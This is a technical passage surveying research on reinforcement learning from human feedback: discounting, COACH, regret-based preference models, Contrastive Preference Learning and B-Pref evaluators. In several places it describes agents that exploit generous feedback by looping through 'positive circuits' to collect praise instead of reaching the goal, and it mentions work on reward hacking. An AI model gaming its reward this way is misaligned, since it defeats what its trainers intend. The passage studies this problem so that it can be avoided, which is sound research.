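Generosity is harmful in these tasks because the reward stops at the goal. Suppose a friendly trainer adds a constant c to every reward. In a task that never ends, every policy gains the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so the best policy does not change. In a task that ends after T steps, the gain is

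$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

which is larger when the agent takes longer.

Knox and Stone therefore repeated the grid experiment with one change. The robot still returned to the start after reaching the water, but the algorithm now treated this as another move in an endless task, so feedback from the next trip counted towards the actions that completed the previous trip. They recruited 25 people for each discount factor γ and kept the data from between 20 and 23 of them. Success rates were now similar at every γ below 1, and the average was highest at γ = 0.99. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time an agent had learned from live human feedback while giving substantial weight to the distant future.

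The far-sighted robots learned something about the goal as well as the route. Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned to reach the water five times and started them from each of ten squares that were not on the shortest path. Of the 19 such robots with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from every square within 100 steps, and robots with lower discount factors did less well. They then blocked the shortest path near the goal. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found another route, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none at lower values. The groups may have explored different parts of the grid during training, which could explain part of the gap in the first test. Still, the second test fits the earlier point that feedback at γ = 0 teaches robots which actions to take but not what the goal is.

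These results depended on updating every state many times per move, which is impossible in a large task. Most practical algorithms concentrate on states near the agent. Knox and Stone built a version of this kind, aVI-TAMER, which plans by simulating 40-step paths from the agent's position, and tested it at γ = 0.99 in the continuing task. The robots averaged 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER, and fewer of them completed all ten trips in the session.

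The likely cause is again the trainers' generosity. Every state starts with a value of zero, and praise raises the values of the states that the agent updates. Familiar states therefore have higher values than unexplored ones, so the agent stays near them and raises their values further. The agent must reach the goal to get the feedback that would make the goal attractive. Starting unexplored states with optimistic values would encourage exploration, but Knox and Stone worry that an agent that explores against its trainer's feedback would seem unable to learn.

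When they ran mountain car as a continuing task, again with an algorithm that favoured nearby states, the cars did better than in the episodic version at every γ of 0.3 or more. Performance peaked at γ = 0.7 and dropped sharply above 0.9, but the peak's advantage over γ = 0 was small enough to be chance.

A last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water. At γ = 0.99, VI-TAMER again did much better when the task continued than when it ended at the pit or the water. In the episodic version, more robots reached the water ten times with aVI-TAMER, the poorer planner, than with VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suggest that aVI-TAMER was less likely to find the positive circuits, which would mean that weaker planning can improve an agent's performance when its objective is wrong.

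They advised using a low discount factor for current applications and treating far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a research goal. This advice takes the trainers' habits as given and does not explain why people give feedback that a reward-maximising agent can exploit.

### Feedback as a message about the right action

Ho and his co-authors answer that trainers do not intend their feedback as something to maximise. They tested this with positive circuits, which a teacher who expects the learner to maximise reward should avoid creating, or remove once the learner starts to loop. A teacher who uses rewards as signs has no reason to do either. In three sets of experiments, people gave feedback on single actions by virtual dogs, on one dog that improved over time, and on learning algorithms that responded to the feedback. People showed a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments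 as signs in all three. An earlier paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), reached the same conclusion from two experiments. These findings fit the grid-world results, in which many trainers punished more when praise stopped working but still left circuits in place.

Ho and colleagues describe a learner that treats feedback as evidence about the policy the teacher has in mind, π*:

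$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

The formula multiplies the prior probability of each policy by how likely each piece of feedback fᵢ would be if that policy were the target. Suppose a state offers two actions, equally plausible at first, and the teacher gives the right kind of feedback 80 per cent of the time. After one "good", the learner is 80 per cent sure that the action is correct. After a second, it is 94 per cent sure. Repeated praise makes the learner more confident but is not itself a reward, so the learner gains nothing by going in circles to collect it. *Policy Shaping* (2013) proposes a similar method, which uses feedback as direct labels on the policy.

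TAMER also treats feedback as a judgment of an action, but it predicts the size of the feedback instead of the probability that the action is right. Both approaches assume that the right judgment of an action doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves.

### Praise for doing better than usual

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this last assumption. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing a patch of green ones. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. After every move, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment)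 to 50 (generous reward).

The dogs did not in fact learn. In the third and last episode, all of them behaved like an alright dog, so every participant judged the same first move from the same square. Only the two earlier episodes differed:

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback on the same later move | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, so the dog seemed to improve | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright, so nothing changed | −18.3 | −23.5 |
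| Good, so the dog seemed to get worse | −10.8 | −18 |

The improving dogs received significantly better feedback than either of the other groups. If people judged only the action, all three groups should have received about the same feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the action's advantage under the agent's current policy π, written Aπ(s,a). This advantage compares the action with the agent's present behaviour, whereas the regret model of preferences compares behaviour with the best available.

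Participants' feedback only partly matched the advantage of each move. For a dog that was already alright, another alright move has an advantage of about zero, but participants punished it. If their feedback had followed advantage, they would also have punished the worsening dogs most. On average they punished the unchanged dogs slightly more, though the difference was not significant. People seem to have considered both whether the dog was improving and whether its move was right. The paper does not report how many people took part.

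The decline in feedback over a session gives some further support to the advantage reading. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that trainers in several TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later. The advantage reading predicts this, because once the agent nearly always chooses the right action, choosing it again is no improvement. Tired trainers would produce the same pattern, as MacGlashan and his co-authors acknowledge. But Li and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an agent was programmed to behave worse whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. Trainers responded with more feedback, which tiredness alone would not explain.

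### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH around the advantage reading. Many reinforcement-learning methods have two parts, a policy that acts and a critic that estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, the basic update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

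where f is the feedback and α sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the chosen action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy alone. Suppose the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, based on a preference score for each. With α = 1, one press of +1 raises the chosen action's score by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5, and its probability goes from 50 to 73 per cent.

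The real-time version assigns feedback to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier, to allow for reaction time. It also keeps a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, so that one press can reinforce a whole sequence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses the same update but limits feedback to −1, 0 or 1. With only these values, a press indicates the direction in which to change the policy but not the size of the advantage.

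TAMER treats weak praise differently from silence, and as a result it can forget a behavior it has learned. MacGlashan's team trained a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once, and it moved forward. The single +1 was less than the model had predicted for staying still, so TAMER lowered that prediction below the one for moving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback strengthens the action that earned it.

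MacGlashan and colleagues used simulations to test what happens when an algorithm interprets a trainer's feedback incorrectly. The agent had to cross a grid by going around a row of bad squares, with feedback from one of three scripted evaluators. The first gave the task's own rewards, mostly at the end. The second gave +1 for every correct move, with extra feedback for the goal and the bad squares. The third gave the exact advantage of each action. The far-sighted learner was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adds up discounted rewards. The researchers ran every combination 99 times.

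| Feedback | Q-learning (γ = 0.99) | TAMER (γ = 0) | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards | Learns well | Can fail to learn | Poor at first; reasonable with an eligibility trace |
| Verdict on each move | Gets stuck in positive circuits | Learns best | Learns well |
| Advantage | Slow; 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improve | Learns best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. COACH performed best overall, although it needed its eligibility trace to learn from task rewards. An algorithm that sums task rewards can make up for a short-sighted trainer because it adds the later feedback itself. TAMER can't do this because it relies on the trainer to judge where each action leads, as does COACH when the feedback it receives is an advantage value.

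On a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three but failed at the other two, which required combining simpler skills. A co-author trained the robot using techniques that suit COACH, including reducing praise as the robot improved, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two methods would perform with untrained users.

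### One learner for three kinds of feedback

A designer rarely knows in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will give. Shah, Halpern and colleagues looked for an algorithm that works with all three kinds in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021). They found that the original COACH ignores the task's discount factor and behaves as if γ were 1. In their example, going right is worth about 10, while the value of going left rises from 4 at γ = 0 to 14 at γ = 1. Right is the better choice whenever γ is below 0.6, but COACH would still go left if it received each step's reward as feedback.

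Their variant, E-COACH, credits each piece of feedback to every earlier action in the episode and shrinks it by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps taken so far:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\gamma^t f_{t+1}\, e_{t+1}$$

The vector e is the eligibility trace, which does not decay in E-COACH. Shah and colleagues prove that this method converges for each kind of feedback.

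If f is the task's immediate reward, each action receives credit for the discounted rewards that follow it. On average, the update then points in the direction that increases the return, as in the standard REINFORCE algorithm.

If f is the advantage, the later terms disappear. An agent that follows its current policy is, on average, neither better nor worse than that policy, so the expected advantage of every future step is zero:

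$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a) = 0$$

Only the feedback on the action itself remains. Adding up future advantages therefore does not count the future twice on average, and the current policy gains no extra praise by continuing to loop.

Shah and colleagues have the trainer give a verdict of 1 when an action matches the target policy and 0 when it does not. Following the target policy earns 1 + γ + γ² and so on, and every wrong action removes a term, so the target policy has the highest return. The proof assumes that this series never ends, so it does not cover episodes where the feedback stops at a goal. Positive circuits arise in these episodes. For example, the dog outside the house can again earn more by stepping back and forth than by going in.

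Shah's team also tested E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning in a 10-by-10 grid. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER failed with immediate rewards and struggled with advantages. MacGlashan and colleagues found the opposite for Q-learning with verdicts. The two teams used different grids and slightly different feedback, and neither experiment shows which difference mattered.

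E-COACH may also converge to a policy that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists, or to a point that is not even a local optimum. The proofs assume that the trainer follows one of the three formulas consistently. To compute an exact advantage, the trainer would need to know the agent's policy, but a person can only estimate it by watching what the agent does.

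## Human preferences between short clips

An evaluator can also compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program can then fit a reward function to the choices. The program needs a preference model, a formula for how likely a person with a given reward function is to choose each clip. If the formula is wrong about how people choose, the program can learn the wrong reward even when the evaluator answers carefully and honestly.

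### Partial return and regret

Cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of how badly a reward function fits the choices. It adds −log P for every choice, where P is the probability that the preference model assigned to the clip the person chose. A choice with a predicted probability of 88 per cent adds 0.13, one with 50 per cent adds 0.69, and one with 12 per cent adds 2.1.

Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers since, modeled the probability that a person prefers the first of two clips as logistic(R₁ − R₂), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). R₁ and R₂ are the clips' partial returns, the sums of the rewards inside each clip. Because the formula depends only on these sums, it assumes that people ignore the situation the agent is in when the clip ends.

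Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed putting the optimal advantage in place of the reward:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} A^* - \sum_{\sigma_2} A^*\Big)$$

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two clips. A clip's regret is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed. It is 0 if every action in the clip is optimal and positive otherwise. When actions have certain results, the values of the states in the middle cancel, as potentials do in reward shaping:

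$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and two clips both start five steps away, where V* = −5.

| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the final state | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

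The partial-return model gives each clip a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The regret model gives the clip that approaches the goal a 98 per cent chance, which is closer to what most people would say. Knox and his co-authors also describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall, but the clip stops just before the crash, so there is no penalty yet. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape, which reduces its reward. The partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the clip in which the car is about to crash.

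The short judging window causes this disagreement. If both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness, the two models give identical probabilities.

### Choices in a delivery task

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk participants a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 points at its destination and lost 50 if it hit a sheep, and either event ended the episode. It lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 on brick, and some squares held a coin that added 1 point or a roadblock that subtracted 1. Participants learned these values as sums of money, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 50 participants and 1,812 preferences remained.

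The regret model had a mean loss of 0.57 on held-out answers and the partial-return model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted individual answers well. A model that gave every chosen clip a probability of 57 per cent would score about the same as the regret model. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" counts as half a choice for each clip and so has a loss of at least 0.69 whatever the prediction.

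A second analysis tested whether people considered more than the reward earned within the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more, with correlations of at least 0.3.

The regret model also needed fewer preferences to learn a good reward function. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model did. With about 180 or more, both models always did. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return model's performance, and without that batch it did worse than a van moving at random.

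Participants in this study knew the exact rewards and could see the whole map, which makes foresight easier than in most real tasks. But the researchers chose a map on which the best route was hard to work out from most squares, which disadvantages a model that assumes people recognise optimal behaviour.

### When choices don't reveal the goal

Knox and his co-authors also asked what an algorithm could learn from unlimited answers about every possible pair of clips. If people followed the regret model exactly, the algorithm could always identify the best policies from their answers. The clips with the lowest regret are those that contain only optimal actions, so a full ranking of clips shows which actions are optimal in every state.

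Answers that follow the partial-return model can leave the best policy undetermined. If each step in the five-step example earned +1 instead of −1, the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. But the change adds the same amount to two clips of equal length, so the predicted choices stay the same. Such comparisons therefore can't determine a constant added to every step's reward, although in a task that ends at a goal, that constant can decide whether the agent goes there. Generous trainers added a similar constant when their praise kept robots away from the water.

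Preferences between clips can also fail to show the best choice when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10 points, while the safe option earns 0. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. In both cases, people who always choose the clip with the larger partial return prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so their answers don't show whether to gamble. Inconsistent answers would help, because the share of people who choose a clip would indicate how much better it is.

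If each clip contains a single action, the discount factor drops out of the partial-return formula, so the choices contain no information about how much the evaluator cares about the future. Comparisons between single language model replies have this form.

### Decisions, outcomes and guesses about the future

The regret model gives a gambler who wins and a gambler who loses the same score, because both made the same decision. Someone who cares about outcomes would prefer the winner. A related formula, the change in expected return, keeps the effect of luck:

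$$\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

The delivery task had no randomness, so this formula and the regret model made identical predictions. The data support the claim that people consider where a clip leads, but can't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) labels its simulated comparisons using the change in expected return, citing the poor fit of partial return to human judgments.

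Both formulas contain V*, the value under optimal behaviour, which the evaluator may not know. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) instead add the reward in the clip to the value the person believes its final state has. They show that an agent can infer the person's goals from these choices, whatever the person believes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret. It argues that regret requires people to know too much about how actions change the world, but that someone watching a clip can learn enough to guess what comes next. For language models that reason in steps, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by how they expect it to continue, so two pieces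 with equal reward so far can be judged differently.

These proposals disagree about how well people see ahead, but they all reject the assumption that people stop at the end of the clip.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Many successful systems nevertheless rely on the partial-return model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The partial-return and regret models both sum some function of state and action over each clip and compare the sums. Fitting finds whichever function explains the choices, whatever the designer calls it. So if people judge by regret, a program that assumes partial return learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, then trains an agent on it as if it were reward.

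In the five-step example, the true reward is −1 for every step. The optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that uses this advantage as its reward still heads for the goal. The same is true in any task, with any discount factor, if the advantage is exact. Optimal actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage, so only a policy that always takes optimal actions achieves the highest possible total, 0. The agent may learn faster than it would from the true reward, because the optimal advantage is what reward shaping produces when the potential is V*. In simulations of 100 small tasks, agents learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward.

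Comparisons don't determine the constant, so an estimate can still go wrong. Suppose every score is too high by c. A step towards the goal now earns c and a step away earns c − 2, so one step in each direction earns 2c − 2. If c is 0.5, this loop loses 1 point and an undiscounted agent goes to the goal. If c is 1.5, the loop gains 1 point and the agent repeats it forever. An agent that takes the action with the highest score in each state goes to the goal in both cases, because a step towards the goal always scores 2 more than a step away.

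If every loop loses points, an agent that adds up the scores will end the episode even when the best policy would keep going. Knox and his co-authors compared the two ways of using the estimate in 1,080 runs on small grids, with choices generated by a script that followed the regret model. The two performed equally well in 1,005 runs, and in 73 of the other 75, the most rewarding loop correctly predicted which would do better. These results help explain why the mistaken assumption often does little damage, but the researchers could not say in advance which estimates would contain a loop that gained points.

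A partial remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of an episode, with the agent remaining in an absorbing state that it can't leave and where it earns 0. The error then adds c to a clip with one move and one step in this state, but 2c to a clip with two moves. The constant no longer cancels, so the answers carry information about it. Adding these clips in 30 random grids moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

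The same argument applies to how developers train chat assistants. Annotators compare single replies, and developers then train the model to maximise each reply's score without counting later turns, which amounts to γ = 0 between turns. (The γ = 1 that Lambert describes applies to the words within a reply.) Knox and colleagues point out that ignoring later turns has no clear justification if the score is a reward. If the score is an optimal advantage, choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct, and the training code is the same under both interpretations.

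Interpreting preferences as judgments of regret only works if annotators have foresight. An annotator who judged by regret would prefer a clarifying question to a hasty answer. If annotators instead rate the two replies at face value, they won't prefer the question, and reinterpreting their scores won't make the assistant ask it. The evidence that people judge by regret comes from a task with a van on a grid, so it is weak evidence of whether annotators anticipate the next turn of a conversation.

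### Learning a policy without a reward

If people judge by regret, the program need not learn a reward at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In that setting, the optimal advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability with which the best policy takes it:

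$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The number α sets the size of the bonus. Substituting this into the regret model removes the advantage and leaves only the policy:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha\sum_{\sigma_2} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

Training adjusts the policy until these probabilities match people's choices. If a policy steps towards the goal 90 per cent of the time and away 10 per cent of the time, and α and γ both equal 1, the predicted chance that people prefer two steps towards the goal to two steps away is 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 99 per cent. For a policy that picks at random, the predicted chance is 50 per cent, so when people choose the approaching clip, training makes the policy step towards the goal more often. The unknown constant causes no trouble, because the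 probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1.

On MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the method matched earlier approaches that used reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times faster and needed a quarter as many parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat them on five of six tasks. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this method.

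Hejna and his co-authors prove that the method finds the best policy given unlimited choices that follow the regret model. With limited data, many policies can fit the choices equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has compared, so in practice the method needs an extra term to discourage those policies. Doing without a reward function also has disadvantages. Knox and his co-authors note that a reward function may carry over better when the environment changes, and that an agent with one can keep improving from the long-term outcomes it experiences.

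### Clips in which some moments matter more

*Preference Transformer* changes a different part of the formula. Its authors question whether reward depends only on the present moment and whether people give every moment of a clip equal weight. Their model compares weighted sums:

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, computes both the reward r̂ₜ and the weight wₜ. One part processes the clip in order and summarises the history at each step, so r̂ₜ depends on everything up to step t. A final layer processes all the steps together and computes how much each one counts, so wₜ depends on the whole clip. The weights help explain people's choices, but the agent receives only the rewards, computed from its recent history.

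The researchers trained agents on recorded behaviour, using real human preferences to fit the rewards:

| Average score by type of task | True task reward | Learned reward without memory | Older network with memory | *Preference Transformer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Handling objects | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

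The gain was largest in the mazes. Memory alone doesn't explain it, since the older recurrent network, the kind Early and colleagues used, also had memory and did worse than the memoryless reward at handling objects. The table also doesn't show whether people look ahead. The formula has no term for the future, but a flexible function fitted to human choices can learn that approaching the exit of a maze is good, just as a supposed reward function can turn out to be an advantage function.

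### Changing how people answer

A designer can try to get people to answer as the formula assumes, instead of changing the formula to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of doing this with the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In one experiment, the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret. This requires knowing the true reward, so the experiment served only to test whether people's answers would change. In another, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it. The last experiment changed only the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

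In one of two follow-ups, the researchers trained people on the delivery task and then asked them about a spaceship with different rewards. In the other, they added tunnels that moved the van to a random exit, so that regret and the change in expected return could differ.

| Intervention | Target model | People with and without it | Shift towards the target | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
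| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Significant | Better |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 43 and 42 | Significant | Better |
| Training, same task | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Significant | Worse |
| Training, same task | Regret | 10 and 10 | Significant | Better |
| Training, new task | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Significant | Better |
| Training, new task | Regret | 10 and 10 | None | Better |
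| New question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | Small but significant | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 and 9 | Not significant | Better |
| New question, tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 and 10 | Not significant | Better |
| New question, tunnels | Regret | 10 and 10 | Not significant | Mixed |

People were successfully trained to follow partial return in the original task, but this produced worse reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that such choices cannot reveal. An evaluator can therefore follow a preference model perfectly and still give less useful answers.

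Training people to calculate regret did not carry over to the spaceship task, perhaps because the calculation tired them. They also had less room to change, because untrained participants already fitted the regret model more closely than trained participants fitted the partial return model. In the tunnel task, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour the change in expected return, but it significantly shifted answers towards regret.

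The most practical finding about short-sighted feedback is that a few words on the screen asking about "immediate outcomes" made people's answers more short-sighted, although their understanding of the task and its rewards stayed the same. However, the training and question experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and their main statistical tests compared individual answers. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the significance levels probably overstate how certain the results are.

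### What the evaluator thinks the agent can do

Regret compares behaviour with that of a perfect agent, but the agent being trained may never become perfect. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a flawless driver. If the evaluator prefers it but the trained car drives imperfectly, the car may go over the edge.

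Dandekar and her co-authors therefore replace the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy that the evaluator imagines the agent will follow. This gives the regret model if the evaluator imagines a perfect agent, and the policy-dependent feedback that MacGlashan and colleagues described if the evaluator imagines that the agent will carry on as it does now. The same issue can arise with clarifying questions, which are better than answering at once only if the assistant can use the reply. If it misunderstands the reply, the conversation might be worth 2 + 1 = 3, less than the 5 from answering at once.

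The best belief, on this account, is the one whose resulting preferences produce the best trained agent. Dandekar and her co-authors prove that if an evaluator misjudges one action's expected return by δ, the trained agent loses at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 could lead to a loss of up to 10 points. The proof assumes noiseless preferences between single actions and an agent that follows all of them.

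In a small grid with cliffs, the team varied how often the agent moved at random and how often a scripted evaluator assumed it did. When the agent made no random moves, its average return was 7.92 with an accurate evaluator and 3.47 with one that assumed half the moves were random. When half the moves were random, the average return was −7.36 with an accurate evaluator and −8.45 with one that assumed a perfect agent. But when 10 per cent of moves were random, the accurate evaluator led to a lower return (1.47) than the one that assumed a perfect agent (3.11).

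To see whether such beliefs affect real people, the team asked participants to compare 15 pairs of driving videos. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Some participants first saw a video of the car driving well, others saw it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a control group saw neither. Of 259 people, 146 passed the quality checks, and the final analysis used 46 from each group. Those who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

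Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about the agent's known limitations. When training alternates with new feedback, they also recommend showing evaluators how the current version behaves before they compare clips. These demonstrations should be representative, because a developer who showed only the agent's successes could lead evaluators to prefer risky behaviour that the agent can't carry out safely.

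## Scripted evaluators compared with people in control tasks

Most research on learning from preferences uses scripted evaluators, because people answer slowly and nobody knows their true reward function. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare two clips. At that pace, the 10,000 comparisons Lee and colleagues allowed in some robot-arm experiments would take 8 to 14 hours per run, and they ran each experiment ten times. A script answers at once, and the experimenter can score the trained agent with the same reward function the script uses.

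The standard script, often called the oracle, always picks the clip with the larger true reward. Its answers follow the partial-return model, which most algorithms also assume. A test with this script therefore shows whether an algorithm can recover a reward from answers that match its assumption, but not whether people answer that way or want what the reward function measures.

### Five imperfect scripts

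B-Pref, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues published in 2021, makes the standard script less perfect in five ways. It generates choices between two clips of H steps with the formula

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t} r_t^{(1)} - \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t} r_t^{(2)}\Big]\Big)$$

Here r is the true reward at each step of clip 1 or clip 2, and β sets how reliably the script picks the clip with the larger sum. At β = 0 it guesses, and as β grows without limit it always picks the larger. The standard script has unlimited β and γ = 1. Each of the others changes one thing:

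| Evaluator | Change from the standard script |
|---|---|
| Noisy | β = 1, so it often errs when the two sums are close |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10 per cent of its answers at random |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when both clips earn very little |
| Undecided | Calls a tie when the two sums are nearly equal |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9, so later steps in the clip count for more |

The noisy evaluator picks the wrong clip 12 per cent of the time when the two clips differ by 2 points, but less than 1 per cent of the time when they differ by 5. The mistaken evaluator is wrong 10 per cent of the time, whatever the gap. For the skipping evaluator, "very little" means less than a tenth of what the current agent earns on average over a clip of that length. For the undecided evaluator, "nearly equal" means that the two clips differ by less than that amount.

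Lee and colleagues tested these evaluators on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. They used PrefPPO, an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues, and PEBBLE, a newer algorithm that reuses old experience by rescoring it whenever the reward model changes. Neither algorithm had information about the evaluator's flaw.

Both algorithms often did badly with the noisy and mistaken evaluators. Softening the labels to allow for errors, a common precaution, helped very little. The skipping and undecided evaluators didn't cause this problem, and on a hard task with a four-legged robot their answers were more useful than the standard script's. This may be because the standard script must pick a winner even when two clips are almost identical, and the reward model then treats a trivial difference as a real preference.

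Lee and colleagues show these results in graphs but don't quantify how much each flaw reduced performance. In their discussion, they don't mention how the algorithms performed with the myopic evaluator.

### A script that forgets the beginning

The myopic evaluator multiplies the reward at step t of an H-step clip by γ^(H−t). With γ = 0.9, the last step has a weight of 1 and the one before it 0.9. In the 50-step clips that Lee and colleagues used for walking, the first step has a weight of 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, and the last ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the total weight. In the 25-step clips of the robot-arm tasks, the first step has a weight of about 0.08.

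Suppose one clip earns 1 point at each of its first 40 steps and none afterwards, while another earns 1 point at each of its last ten steps and none before. The standard script ranks the first clip higher, by 40 points to 10, while the myopic script ranks the second higher, by 6.5 to 3.4.

Forgetting the start of a clip is a plausible human weakness, but it is unrelated to foresight. In the earlier comparison between two steps towards a goal and two steps away from it, both clips score −2 under the standard script and −1.9 under the myopic script, so they tie under each. A person who looked ahead would choose the clip that approaches the goal.

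To vary foresight, an experimenter would have to vary how much the evaluator counts the value of the final state:

$$\sum_{\sigma} r + \kappa V^*(s_{\text{end}})$$

Setting κ = 0 gives the standard script. At κ = 1, the approaching clip scores −2 − 3 = −5 and the retreating clip scores −2 − 7 = −9, so the evaluator prefers the approaching clip. None of the evaluators in B-Pref includes the second term. Even the one Lee and colleagues call perfectly rational ignores what happens after the clip ends, so it would prefer the car about to hit the wall to the one that escapes with a scrape.

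Emphasising the end of a clip might partly make up for this missing foresight. If a walking robot stumbles halfway through a clip and stays on the ground, the last few timesteps predict what comes next better than the first few do. In such a task, the script labelled myopic could agree with a far-sighted person more often than the standard script does.

### The first comparisons with people

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared people with the standard script in eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. These experiments are still useful because they tested both kinds of evaluator on the same problems, although learning methods have since improved. By 2021, PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO on most of the B-Pref tasks.

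On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on 700 human comparisons, or on 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted ones. The human comparisons were usually only slightly less effective, ranging from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, depending on the task. In most of the Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as agents trained on the same number of scripted ones, or slightly worse, and often matched agents trained on 40 per cent fewer scripted ones.

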